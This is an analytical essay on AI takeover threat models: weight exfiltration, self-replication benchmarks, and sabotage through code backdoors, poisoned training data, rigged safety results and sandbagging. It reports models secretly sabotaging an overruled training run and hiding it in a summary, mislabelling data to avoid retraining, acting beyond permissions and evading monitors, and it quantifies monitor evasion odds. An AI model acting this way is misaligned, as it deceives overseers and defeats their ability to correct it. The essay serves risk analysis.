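Yudkowsky's best-known argument is about the first attempt to align a dangerous AI, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about single actions. In 2022 he wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone. He agreed that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that if they make a bad enough mistake with a stronger one, nobody will be left to learn from it.

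This claim is about how many chances people get, and it doesn't imply anything about how many actions the AI needs, as Yudkowsky (2026) explains in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). His main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. The line left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that an army would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through the forest and France fell.

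The invasion involved many separate clashes, and France could lose any one of them and keep fighting. But it could not lose the campaign and then go back to 1929 to extend the line across the Ardennes. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a war allows many tries because its battles do.

The number of actions and the number of chances can vary independently:

| | People can try again | People cannot try again |
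| --- | --- | --- |
| One action | A programmer runs a faulty program, then fixes it | Engineers send a faulty update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars |
| Many actions | A company keeps redesigning a running shoe | France loses the campaign of 1940 |

In the Viking case, one small change destroyed the means of correcting it, much as the backdoor would in Shlegeris's story. NASA had built the lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve how it used its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have repaired the mistake. Unlike in Shlegeris's story, the engineers soon knew something was wrong.

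A takeover with thousands of steps can be just as final as one with a single step. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan about how AI might cause a catastrophe, Christiano described a world in which machines do almost all the important intellectual work. There might be ten billion people and a hundred billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. People gradually lose track of what is going on. He compared them to someone rich on paper who keeps giving instructions, finds that nothing happens and can't discover whom to hold accountable.

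As with the hospital that trained too few radiologists, people could reverse the early handovers but not the later ones, and by then the AI systems could also resist any attempt to reverse them. People may have thousands of chances to stop the process while it is under way, but if they miss all of them, they can't start again with different AI systems.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggests defining a critical try as one in which trying is likely to prevent further attempts. Stopping an asteroid on course for Earth wouldn't qualify if people could launch another mission after the first failed, though they would face a deadline. It would qualify if their only defence were a shield close to Earth that they couldn't test until the asteroid arrived. Creating a superintelligence would qualify because the superintelligence could stop anyone from making a better one. Running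 the AI's code in Shlegeris's data centre would also qualify if the AI can keep the backdoor hidden.

Another reader describes the same problem in terms of speed: a system can't be saved once it goes off course faster than people can correct it. The faulty Viking update left engineers unable to correct the lander at all. France overestimated how long the German advance would take and how quickly its own army could respond. By this account, a defender should care less about how many steps an attack has than about whether they can all be completed before anyone can correct the problem.

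Having only one chance doesn't make failure likely, either. In the same discussion, commenters point out that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, notes that the first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since a drinker who wrongly assumes it isn't deadly won't live to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. People also succeed at some hard things on the first attempt, such as the moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

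### How much people can learn beforehand

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that safer conditions can be similar enough in the case of AI. They explain why in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "Before" is the period when AI systems could not kill everyone if they wanted to, and "After" is the period when they could. Developers have to do all their testing Before and need the results to still hold After.

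Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can seize power to deciding whether a colleague called Bob should become dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up. Developers might try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real opportunity to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI foolish enough to fall for fake weapons is a different system from one that can recognise real ones.

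Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn before it. He accused Yudkowsky of sometimes sliding from "you only get one critical try" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". For example, researchers can study small models that deceive people and see which remedies work. Christiano also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become smarter, so they would not have to go straight from weak AI to strong AI. He thinks the real difficulty is institutional. Companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before they go ahead.

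Christiano thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempower people, leaving them little opportunity to resist. But he doesn't expect a single failure to lead rapidly to doom through some miraculous technology. Before any AI can overpower humanity that way, he expects weaker ones either to have killed people by more boring means or to have greatly advanced human research.

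Some readers thought Christiano had misrepresented Yudkowsky, who had never said that people could learn nothing. One compared Christiano's argument to being asked whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay the rent and replying that selling pictures brings in money. The reply is true but doesn't address whether the money will be enough. Christiano's defenders and critics both quoted Sam Marks, who had made a similar criticism of Yudkowsky in 2022. Most of the disagreement seems to be about how much people can learn, and neither Yudkowsky's historical examples nor Christiano's general optimism can settle it. The answer depends on how long developers have with weaker systems, how well they use that time and how closely those systems resemble the dangerous ones.

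Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy that relies on learning from failures. Developers of early general-purpose AI would expect some of their models to turn out misaligned and would concentrate on catching and fixing them, much as bumpers keep a child's badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. This could work well as long as the developer can still notice the problem and retrain the model. A misaligned model that controlled the data centre could prevent both.

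A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it expects more powerful systems to replace it soon. A failed attempt would warn people, but it would not show them how an AI behaves when its chance of success is 95% or more.

Shlegeris recommends the book to general readers, but in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) he says it fails to address crucial counterarguments and did not persuade him of its thesis. Lawfare's review also finds the thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares cannot settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Shlegeris's data-centre story takes place in that period.

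Carlsmith tries to define a critical try more precisely by asking when AI systems would first have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. One AI might have this advantage alone, or a group of AIs might have it only if they coordinated. People could also lose control without any communication between the AIs, if enough AIs happened to seize power within the same period.

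He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from gaining such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it, and that they may be able to. Groups of AIs are harder to guard against, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others. Cutting off communication between AIs might prevent them from coordinating, but it wouldn't help if they all acted separately in response to the same war or natural disaster. More time between their attempts would help. People may have dealt with an AI that escaped in January by the time another escapes in July, but they probably won't have if the second escapes only a few days after the first.

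Carlsmith's definition of "decisive strategic advantage" requires only that an AI would win if it tried. If Shlegeris is right, a fairly weak AI could meet that definition. An AI that could plant a backdoor and reliably turn it into a takeover would have the advantage before it planted anything, even though it would lose an open fight at that point. The first critical try might then be an ordinary code change by a system that nobody considered dangerous.

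That is a problem for anyone who plans to become careful only once superintelligence is close, but it makes the risk easier to study. An AI that needs only the skills of a good engineer is probably quite similar to systems that developers can already test. Developers can give those systems fake opportunities to plant a backdoor and see which ones take them, and these systems should be easier to fool than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about fake weapons still applies, but it is a stronger objection to tests meant to predict the behavior of the much more powerful systems that Habryka was worried about.

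## Copying a model's weights to outside computers

Shlegeris came to think that an AI was about as likely to escape from its data centre as to take control of it. In most versions of the escape, the AI copies its weights to computers outside its developer's control, which researchers call weight exfiltration. An AI working alone would have to complete about six stages, rather than a single act, before the copy could cause a catastrophe.

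| Stage | What the AI has to do | What could still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching the weights | Gain access to machines that store or run the file | Refusing or withdrawing access |
| Moving them out | Send the whole file to an outside computer | Cutting the connection before the transfer ends |
| Running them elsewhere | Get the model working on enough suitable chips | Finding those chips and switching them off |
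| Paying for computers | Keep earning, borrowing or stealing money or machine time | Freezing accounts, closing rentals |
| Surviving removal | Make new copies at least as fast as people delete old ones | Finding and deleting every copy |
| Growing strong enough | Gain money, skills or helpers that it lacked at the start | Stronger defences, rival AI systems |

Moving the weights out is the stage that nobody can reverse, except perhaps in the first few hours. During that time, if the developer knows which rented server received the file, it can ask the hosting company to wipe the disk. But the staff would also need to know that nobody had made another copy, and wiping the disk doesn't show that. Once a copy is in unknown hands, nobody can recall or retrain it, so in Christiano's formula, k (the delay before developers can correct the model) becomes infinite for that copy.

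An agent can also do harm on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's computers. Getting out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, doesn't require moving the weights. The developer can still switch off a model that runs on the developer's own chips.

Copying a model's weights to outside computers is irreversible, but it isn't enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. If the AI became honest right after the transfer, the only result would be a large file on somebody's disk. Companies that publish their models' weights deliberately take the same irreversible step with every release. For instance, anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B, and Alibaba could not get it back. No catastrophe has followed from such releases. This doesn't show that an escaped frontier model would be harmless, because the published models are weaker than the best private ones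 and most people who run them want ordinary help.

The later stages also cost money. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters at one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. If a chip holds 80 gigabytes, the copy needs at least 13 chips, or about 16 with some working memory. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $29,000 a month. An agent that earned a few thousand dollars a month from honest programming could not keep this model running, though it could run a small one.

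### Two hours or nine days

The time needed to send the same one-terabyte file depends on the connection speed. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

The agent might type the same single command in both cases. But suppose an engineer looks at the outgoing traffic once a day. If the fast transfer starts at a random time, there is only about a 9% chance that the engineer looks while it is running. The slow transfer lasts through at least nine inspections. If each has an even chance of catching it, the agent gets past all nine about once in 500 attempts. (This assumes that the inspections are independent, which nine looks at one falsified log would not be.)

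Interrupting the transfer late is nearly as good as interrupting it early, because a model won't run with only half its weights. A thief with skilled researchers might be able to repair a file with a small piece missing. Still, the defenders lose most of what they are protecting near the end, so cutting the connection on the eighth day would usually be enough.

Anthropic relies on this effect. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists security measures that include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. The report describes the model's weights as multi-terabyte. A five-terabyte file would take 11 hours to copy at the higher speed in the example and 46 days at the lower one.

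A developer can't make every connection that slow, because it has to send answers to its customers. A data centre that sends out a million words a second, at about six bytes a word, needs roughly 48 megabits per second of bandwidth. At that rate, a terabyte of data can be sent out in under two days. So the strictest limits have to go on particular connections rather than on the whole data centre.

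Anthropic also says that asynchronous monitoring, in which people or AI systems review an agent's actions some time afterwards, is unsuitable against actions that nobody can undo. It can still work against weight exfiltration, which seems an obvious example of such an action, if the connection is slow enough that a review a day later comes before the copying becomes irreversible. A slow connection gives the developer more chances to stop the copying, even if the AI itself stays the same.

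### What the AI would have to get right

Anthropic has assessed this pathway repeatedly, and its reasons for reassurance have changed. In the 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic expected an attempt to begin with a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions. Defenders would therefore have few chances to catch the AI while it is easiest to stop, although each chance would be a good one. Afterwards, the AI would need to work at difficult tasks for a sustained period.

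To succeed, Opus 4 would have had to plan the theft without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, then get past the transfer limits and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, preferably without a visible failure. Outside Anthropic, it would also have needed to deal with a computing provider and some source of money without making either suspicious. Anthropic thought Opus 4 would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, because it was unreliable at complicated tasks that took more than tens of minutes.

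The tests of what Opus 4 would choose to do were less reassuring about the later stages. It never tried to copy itself out on its own initiative, even in staged situations where success looked very likely. Testers saw attempts only in unusual conversations that led it, over many turns, to believe that escaping was the ethical choice. But when they tested it as though it were already running on an outside server with altered instructions, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals those instructions gave it. It also seemed unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened, so a developer that lost the weights could not rely on the copy to do either.

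By April 2026, several of the reasons for reassurance had weakened. Anthropic rated how much each reason contributed to its confidence, but grouped them slightly differently in the two documents, so the match in the table is approximate.

| Reason for reassurance | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model probably wouldn't try | Moderate | Moderate |
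| Anthropic would probably notice | Strong | Weak |
| Security would probably stop it | Moderate | Weak |
| The copy would struggle to sustain itself | Moderate | Not rated separately |
| Success would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |

Anthropic still thought that operating self-sufficiently on outside computers was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. It also thought any given escape attempt was somewhat unlikely to succeed and that a failed one would probably alert staff. But the case for safety now depends more on the model not wanting to escape and on an escape not mattering very much. Anthropic even suggested that catching Claude in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

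The claim of limited harm is the weakest part, because it depends on the later stages being hard, and newer models are improving at them. Anthropic itself points out that the copy could lead to harm even if it fails at the third stage, running its own affairs, because it now sits somewhere with weaker security, where people who want the weights can steal them. By moving the weights there, the AI could already have done the hardest part of the theft.

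*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August *Risk Report*, says that Anthropic expects irreversible harm from its internal use of AI to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which unmonitored copies run on the company's own machines. Anthropic argues that it would probably contain either one before it caused catastrophic harm. A related argument is that a model would have to get many things right to succeed by any of the eight pathways. The commentary treats this as more of a heuristic than an argument, which seems fair, since a long list of requirements is reassuring only if the model is likely to fail some of them.

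Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future attempts, and he rejects the claim that the harm would be limited. He sees no reason to presume that the result "would not be quite bad" if the unreleased Model 2 got out. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice. During one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites on three occasions. The company found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

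*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another incident that bears more directly on theft. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and no automated monitor covered any of them. Staff found out when one sub-agent deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. Copying a file leaves the original in place and doesn't interrupt any jobs, so staff would not have discovered a theft of weights this way.

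Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes expanding its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. That should make failed attempts and slow transfers easier to catch, but it would help less against a transfer that finishes before anyone reads the transcript.

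### Measurements of replication

Researchers have been testing whether AI systems can copy themselves since at least 2023, when the Alignment Research Center found an early GPT-4 ineffective at it. That result is now out of date. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divided the problem into obtaining resources, copying weights out, getting a copy running on new computers and keeping it running. It tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks.

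The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts for 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance for only nine families. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. In a later summary, the institute reported a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests for the best models of 2025, up from about 5% in 2023.

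More recent tests combine the stages. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had agents find the weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable computers, break in, install a model and start a working copy. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, Qwen 3.6-27B spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country and taking about 50 minutes per successful hop. According to corsummit.netlify.app, the 81% rate was for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4 and the Qwen model each succeeded 33% of the time.

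Such a jump doesn't require a dramatic change in skill at any one step. An agent that gets each step right 87% of the time completes a 20-step task about 6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real agents can notice mistakes and try again, but it shows how quickly a long chain of steps can stop providing protection as agents improve.

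The 81%, however, measures Claude's skill at breaking in and installing another model, not its ability to take its own weights from Anthropic. Outside groups can't test that ability because Anthropic keeps the weights private. The size of the file also affects how long copying takes. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes less than four minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, and a larger model would take longer. We can therefore learn little from these tests about the stage at which a frontier developer has its best chance to interrupt the copying.

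In October 2026, Anthropic announced experiments on small models that might spread through poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Gupta reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (2026) that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

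*ИИ-черви становятся реальностью* ("AI worms are becoming reality"), from the-geek.ru, reports that a nine-billion-parameter model got AI running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried. The agents were slow on such weak machines, and one new infection could take more than a day.

That speed matters for the fifth stage, surviving removal. Suppose every copy makes one new copy a day. If people take three days on average to find and delete a copy, it leaves three successors, and the number of copies keeps growing. If they take twelve hours, it leaves half a successor on average, and the copies die out. But a single copy that nobody finds can start the process again, and no central switch would turn them all off. Palisade's agent takes under an hour per hop, so it would leave defenders much less time, as long as it could still find vulnerable computers.

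None of these tests included defenders trying to find the copies. The best evidence of how current models behave toward strangers online was gathered by accident. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, deliberately giving the agents internet access and removing the usual safeguards. Agents acted against real targets in ten of the runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5, according to ai.rud.is. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using one account to submit it and another to make it look approved. The agent had also picked the wrong project. Posing as two people takes some of the skills an agent would need to rent computers under a false name, but an agent that attacks the wrong target would probably have trouble staying hidden for months.

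A model could also spread without becoming strong enough to do catastrophic harm. A thousand TV boxes each running a small model can't match one frontier model, because small models make mistakes that larger ones avoid, and slow connections make it hard for the boxes to work on one problem together. A full-sized copy would be more capable, but it would need data-centre chips, which are expensive and whose owners notice when somebody else is using them. Meanwhile, its developer would be training more capable successors. The copy's best option might be to find people willing to help it.

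### When people steal the weights

People can also steal the weights, and some of them already have everything the escaped AI would have to look for. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable state hackers, and proposed five levels of security to match. They did not think developers could yet reach the top level, which is meant to withstand the most determined operations by leading states.

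Anthropic designed its current safeguards to protect only against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. In May 2025, it expanded the list of attackers its security standard doesn't cover to include all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state has compromised (Anthropic, 2026). A "sophisticated insider" is someone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic also says it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access. An agent with such access somewhat resembles the insiders the standard doesn't cover.

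According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the best state attackers from stealing model weights. It also expects theft to become more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers.

Stealing access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they had access to for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never had the weights, so they could not run the models once the key stopped working. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic's quick response would not have stopped them from running the models.

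A government that steals the weights needs far fewer later steps than an AI acting alone. It can run the model in its own data centre, pay for the electricity and have its engineers train away the model's refusals. It doesn't have to hide from a hosting company or survive attempts at removal, because the developer can't send anyone in to switch the machines off. This reduces the six stages to three: reaching the weights, moving them out and deciding what to do with them. Once the transfer is complete, the developer can no longer stop the government from using the model without outside help.

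Even then, the theft becomes a catastrophe only if the government uses the model for something catastrophic, or runs it so carelessly that the model does something catastrophic itself. How much the theft matters also depends on which models are already public. ai.rud.is considers the openly available GLM 5.3 about as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would give a government little that it couldn't download. Stealing a model well ahead of every public one would matter more, particularly if it could help to build weapons or speed up the thief's own AI research.

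## Sabotage of code, training data and safety research

An AI can sabotage its developer with permissions it already has, because its ordinary job is to write code, produce training examples and run experiments. Stealing its own weights, by contrast, requires getting a very large file past the people guarding it. Sabotage usually does little harm until someone logs in through a backdoor the AI left in the code, trains a model on its bad data or relies on its false result. A developer that discovers the problem before then can often fix it with little effort.

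The table compares four forms of sabotage. The delays are rough guesses.

| Form | Acts needed | Delay before harm | Who could find it meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor in code | Possibly one | Minutes to years, until somebody uses it | Code reviewers, security staff, anyone who later reads the code |
| Poisoned training data | Hundreds of documents, perhaps from one script | Months, until a developer trains and uses a new model | People who filter the data or test the new model |
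| Targeted interference with a safety result | A few | Hours to months, until somebody relies on the result | Researchers who check or repeat the experiment |
| Diffuse sabotage through weaker work | Hundreds or thousands | Months or years | Researchers who notice a pattern across many tasks |

### A backdoor in code

A single change to a few lines of code can create a backdoor. Suppose an agent rewrites the program that checks passwords on an internal server so that it lets in anyone who types a certain 40-character username. The agent doesn't need to do anything else, but the backdoor might stay in the company's code for two years before anyone uses it. The company can therefore have a long time to find and remove the backdoor after a single act, but that time ends without warning when an intruder logs in.

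The AI in Shlegeris's data centre uses its backdoor almost at once, which leaves defenders very little time. Anthropic's risk reports focus on a slower plan, in which a model leaves security holes for a later misaligned model to find. The later model has to find a hole that the company's engineers, who can read the same code, have missed. If the model is only slightly better than the engineers at finding holes, they have a good chance of finding the planted one first. If it is far better, it can probably break in through ordinary mistakes and gains little from a planted hole. Anthropic concluded in February that the plan would probably take a lot of strategic thinking, many attempts, or both.

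This is a good argument, but it is weaker if the two models reason similarly, because a successor trained in much the same way might look first where its predecessor would have hidden something.

The more attempts an AI's sabotage requires, the more likely a monitor is to catch it. In February, an automatic monitor at Anthropic read at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A single attempt had up to a 90% chance of never reaching that monitor, but the chance that thirty attempts in separate sessions would all escape a 10% sample was only about 4%. If the monitor recognised just half of the attempts it read, the chance of all thirty getting past it was about 21%. A person also had to review code before it entered the shared codebase, which further reduced the AI's chance of success.

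Anthropic argues that catching even a fairly low share of attempts would probably be enough, because one clear case would lead staff to look for the others. This works against an AI that needs many attempts, but not against one that needs only a single well-written backdoor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the case for Claude Opus 4.6, recommends raising the monitor's coverage from 10% to nearly 100%. That change would help most against a single attempt. METR otherwise agreed with Anthropic that code backdoors contributed little to the risk from that model.

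By April, Anthropic thought that if Claude Mythos Preview introduced a security hole, it would most likely do so as a side effect of something else, such as removing a check that was blocking its task. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would hide such a change, and reviewers can find an unhidden change much more easily.

### Two backdoors that people planted

Human attackers have already tried to sabotage code on a large scale. xz is a free compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending its volunteer maintainer small, useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan gained permission to publish new versions and, on February 24, 2024, released one with a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run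 commands on many of the affected machines.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported the backdoor 34 days later. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few computers in ordinary use.

The attack on SolarWinds, an American company that sells network management software, went much further. Intruders were inside its systems by September 2019 and practised that autumn by inserting harmless code into its product. Customers began downloading updates with a real backdoor in late March 2020. Nobody publicly identified it until December, more than eight months later, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in at its own offices to the software. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update, and the intruders had used the backdoor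 to break further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

In the xz case, the harmful release was a single act, but the attacker needed more than two years to gain the authority to make it. This preparation gave defenders fewer chances to stop the attack than its length suggests, because most of the work was useful and a reviewer would have had little reason to object. An AI agent at a frontier developer might not need this preparation, because the developer gives it access to the code from the start.

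SolarWinds is better evidence against the claim that sabotage takes one step. Planting the backdoor only gave the intruders a way in. They then had to choose victims, log in, move between machines and copy files, and they did this for months inside organisations with their own security staff. Each step was an opportunity to stop them if somebody was looking in the right place, but the organisations missed nearly all of these opportunities.

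Freund and FireEye were both investigating something else when they found the backdoors. We also only know about backdoors that someone found, so these cases probably make discovery look more reliable than it is.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a model's training data by adding examples that teach the model behaviour its developer doesn't want. The behaviour usually appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Many people assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

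In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a made-up keyword and then random text, to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the keyword. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran repeats, for a total of 72 models.

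Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data worked on models of every size tested, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, it should have taken over 5,000 documents. The 250 that were enough made up about 0.00016% of that model's training data.

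The researchers chose a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure. They did not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or pursue a secret goal, and their largest model was small by the standards of frontier developers. Later training might also remove such a backdoor. The hardest part for an outsider may be getting the documents into the training data, but a model that writes training data for its successor could add them directly.

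Such a model could write all 250 documents with one script, but poisoning takes more than that single act. The developer still has to filter the data, train on it and test the result, which takes months and gives several teams a chance to notice.

Anthropic is mainly concerned about a successor that pursues the wrong goals, which is harder to cause than gibberish. The model would have to add enough poisoned data to change its successor's goals while keeping each example subtle and the visibly suspicious portion small. Anthropic argued in February that it would be hard for very subtle poison to outweigh ordinary training on clean data. METR objected that this wasn't obviously true and that Anthropic hadn't explained it, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its report in March.

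The October experiments suggest that the answer depends on the trigger. Clean text almost never contains a made-up keyword, so training on it doesn't teach the model to respond normally to that keyword. A general change in a model's aims would affect its behaviour all the time, and ordinary training would keep pushing against it. Anthropic's claim therefore seems much more plausible for broad changes than for triggered ones.

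In April, Anthropic accepted that poisoned data is much easier to write if it takes effect only on a trigger. The difficulty is choosing a trigger that testers won't try but that will come up later, when it matters. Anthropic was also concerned about data for training future monitors, which it usually reviews less strictly. A model might put a secret signal in the instructions for generating examples, and another copy might recognise the signal and write bad examples. The code connecting the two copies could look innocent. Anthropic thought this might be too difficult for Mythos Preview without reasoning about it in writing, where a monitor could see it. Even so, it lowered its rating of data review and monitoring from moderate to weak as a protection against poisoning.

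A model can also distort training data by mislabelling it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt said instead that "compliant" transcripts would be used as the bad examples. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the model was changing its labels according to how they would be used in training.

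A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a usable label, which the researchers consider acceptable. They also chose transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, topics Claude models tend to care about, so the high rates don't carry over to ordinary labelling. Still, a consistently biased judge could distort thousands of labels without any plan connecting them.

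### Interference with a safety result

Suppose a company tests how often its monitor catches attacks by AI agents, and the true rate is 60%. An agent edits the scoring script so that blank responses count as catches, which raises the measured rate to 95%. That one edit is enough to mislead the company if it relies on this test alone. But if another team repeats the test with its own script, it will get 60% and investigate the difference.

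Anthropic's argument about targeted sabotage depends on that second team. The company says it tries not to rely too heavily on any one experiment, and that it investigates a finding in more ways the more it relies on it. An AI would therefore have to find important results that few people will check, and distort them without looking suspicious. Staff could reverse most of the damage if they caught it reasonably quickly. Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, since a bad interpretation doesn't leave faulty code behind.

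The sabotage in the best example from Lynch and colleagues was not technically difficult. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. The team wanted to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected that this would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew its consent, but the project lead overruled it and scheduled the training run for ten that night.

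Gemini found that the training program would use a local file, if there was one, without checking that it matched the approved version. Gemini created a file of the right shape filled with zeros. The program trained for three hours, reported success and removed nothing. Gemini posted a summary that left out what it had done, but disclosed everything when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

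The damage came from one file, and one misleading summary hid it. The team had several ways to find out, because the file was still there, the diagnostic measurements had barely changed, and a few direct questions were enough to get a confession. They could have repeated the run, as long as they asked before anyone used the new model.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, stopped or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team each time.

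These results show that a leading model can find a weak point in a research pipeline and choose secret sabotage over open refusal without being told to. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real laboratories, because the researchers searched for situations that would produce it and developed this one mostly against two models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini said it might be in a test. It sabotaged secretly at fairly similar rates whether or not it said so, but 20 runs are too few to determine whether its suspicions affected its behavior.

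Gemini was also objecting to one experiment. It showed no sign of the kind of long-term plan that Anthropic's pathways describe, and a single evening's work doesn't test whether a model could keep up a deception for months. Its confession is mildly encouraging, because asking a model what it did takes little effort, but an AI that wanted to cause a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to lie.

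### Consistently weaker work

Diffuse sabotage requires only easy acts that look like honest mistakes, such as writing slow code or giving a wrong explanation of a bug. To cause a catastrophe this way, an AI would have to do this constantly while keeping its error rate close to what people expect from its performance on other work.

The evidence of such sabotage is correspondingly weak. Suppose a model fails 10% of its ordinary tasks but deliberately raises its failure rate on safety research to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to grade about 1,800 tasks of each kind. Even then, the difference wouldn't show that the AI had acted against its developers' intentions, because safety tasks might simply be harder. Anthropic similarly says that research areas differ too much for it to be confident of spotting sandbagging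 from weak performance in some of them. By contrast, an engineer who found the strange username in the password backdoor would know at once that something was wrong.

This is why Anthropic treats diffuse underperformance separately. Its general argument about safeguards is that an AI would have to take difficult steps to carry out a small number of serious acts, and would probably give itself away. That argument doesn't cover sabotage made up of many simple acts that never look serious. In August, the company again excluded diffuse sandbagging from its argument that a model would probably need several attempts and that staff would catch at least one. Staff could examine many instances of sandbagging and mistake them all for ordinary errors.

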